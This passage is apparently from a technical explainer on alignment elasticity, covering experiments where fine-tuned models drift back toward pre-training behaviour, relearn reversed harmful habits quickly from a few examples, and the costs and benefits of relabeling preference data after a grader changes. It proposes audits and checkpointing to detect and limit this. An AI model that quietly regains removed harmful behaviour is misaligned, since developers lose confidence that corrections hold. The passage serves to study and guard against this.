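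The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides are proportional up to constant factors. If pre-training used a thousand times as much data as alignment, a small disturbance would damage alignment roughly a thousand times as fast.

A second experiment compared training forward and backward. The researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss in every comparison, across three models and three datasets. For example, with Llama2-7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721.

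This evidence suggests that an old grader's influence should also be fairly easy to reverse, because models return toward pre-training, not toward the old grader. But if a developer trained on 100,000 old pairs and then on 5,000 corrected ones, the theorem suggests by analogy that later disturbances would erode the correction faster than they would erode the old standard. Ji and colleagues didn't test this case. The theorem also assumes a particular data distribution and a model that fits all the datasets together, whereas developers usually train on them in sequence.

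*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual examples and reports that those with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the training text, are the most likely to trigger a return to earlier behavior. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the quick return works in both directions. A few steps of training on good answers greatly reduced harmful behavior that a model had learned from bad ones.

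Models can keep a trace of earlier training after that training has been reversed. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior for different lengths of time, reversed the training until their scores were close to the original baseline, then trained them toward the behavior again. Models with longer initial training relearned the behavior faster, although all started the last stage with similar scores. This happened with safe answers, harmful behavior, and positive and negative film reviews.

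Their theory explains how this is possible. Let $a$ be the probability that an answer will show the behavior. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the model's next-word probabilities in answers that do and don't show it, and $p$ those in the training text. In a simplified case, the change in $a$ is proportional to

$$a(1-a)\Big[-a\sum_i (q^+_i)^2 + (1-a)\sum_i (q^-_i)^2 + \sum_i (q^+_i - q^-_i)\,p_i\Big]$$

The first two terms describe the model's resistance to change, and the last describes the pull of the training text. Suppose two models each show an old habit in 10% of their answers, and the training text always starts with a word that appears only in answers with the habit. This word starts 20% of those answers in the first model and 60% in the second. The pull toward the habit is then three times as strong in the second model, although the word starts only 2% of all answers in the first model and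 6% in the second.

A model that seems free of an old habit could therefore pick it up again quickly from a few leftover answers. To check for this, a developer could take copies of the corrected model and of a model that never had the habit, train both on the same set of old examples, and compare how fast they learn. This audit is a proposal based on the procedure of Huang and colleagues. Their experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning with limited data, so it isn't certain that habits from reinforcement learning leave the same trace.

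### When removal does more harm than good

Removing old judgments can discard useful data, and the new grader may be worse than the old one. An audit shows how large these risks are. If a developer has 100,000 old pairs and the current grader would reverse 12% of them, dropping all the pairs would eliminate 12,000 disputed labels along with 88,000 on which the versions agree. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, losing that much data under an unchanged standard would have made the policy worse.

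Relabeling keeps the pairs but relies on the new grader being right. If people agreed with it on 36 of the 48 reversed pairs in the sample, relabeling would correct about 9,000 labels and make about 3,000 wrong, a net gain of 6,000 correct labels. If they agreed with it less than half the time, relabeling would introduce more errors than it fixed.

Selective relabeling can do better than either. Suppose the revision was meant to fix a length bias, and 32 of the 48 reversed pairs contain answers of very different lengths. People agree with the new version on 30 of those but on only 6 of the other 16. Relabeling only pairs with a large difference in length would correct about 7,500 labels and make about 500 wrong, for a net gain of 7,000. With so few pairs in each group, the developer should confirm the pattern on a new sample before relabeling.

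Researchers have also started to design training methods for cases where only some preferences have shifted. *PEARL* (2026) describes one that uses selective forgetting. In one test, the preferences of 75% of users changed quickly over the first three of ten training epochs and then settled. All methods lost reward during the change, but PEARL's method finished 3.6 points ahead of one that explored less.

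A newer judgment shouldn't always take priority, even if the grader is accurate. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, treats the weight of new preferences relative to old ones as an open design choice and raises the question of whether high-level safety rules should outrank later preferences. For instance, a developer might let a new grader change judgments about style but require a separate review before it reverses judgments about safety.

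A developer can make relabeling reversible by keeping the judgments from every version of the grader and choosing which ones to train on. Scores take very little storage compared with the answers they belong to. If the new grader turns out to be worse, the old labels are still available. The trained weights are harder to restore, which is a good reason to save a checkpoint before each change of grader.
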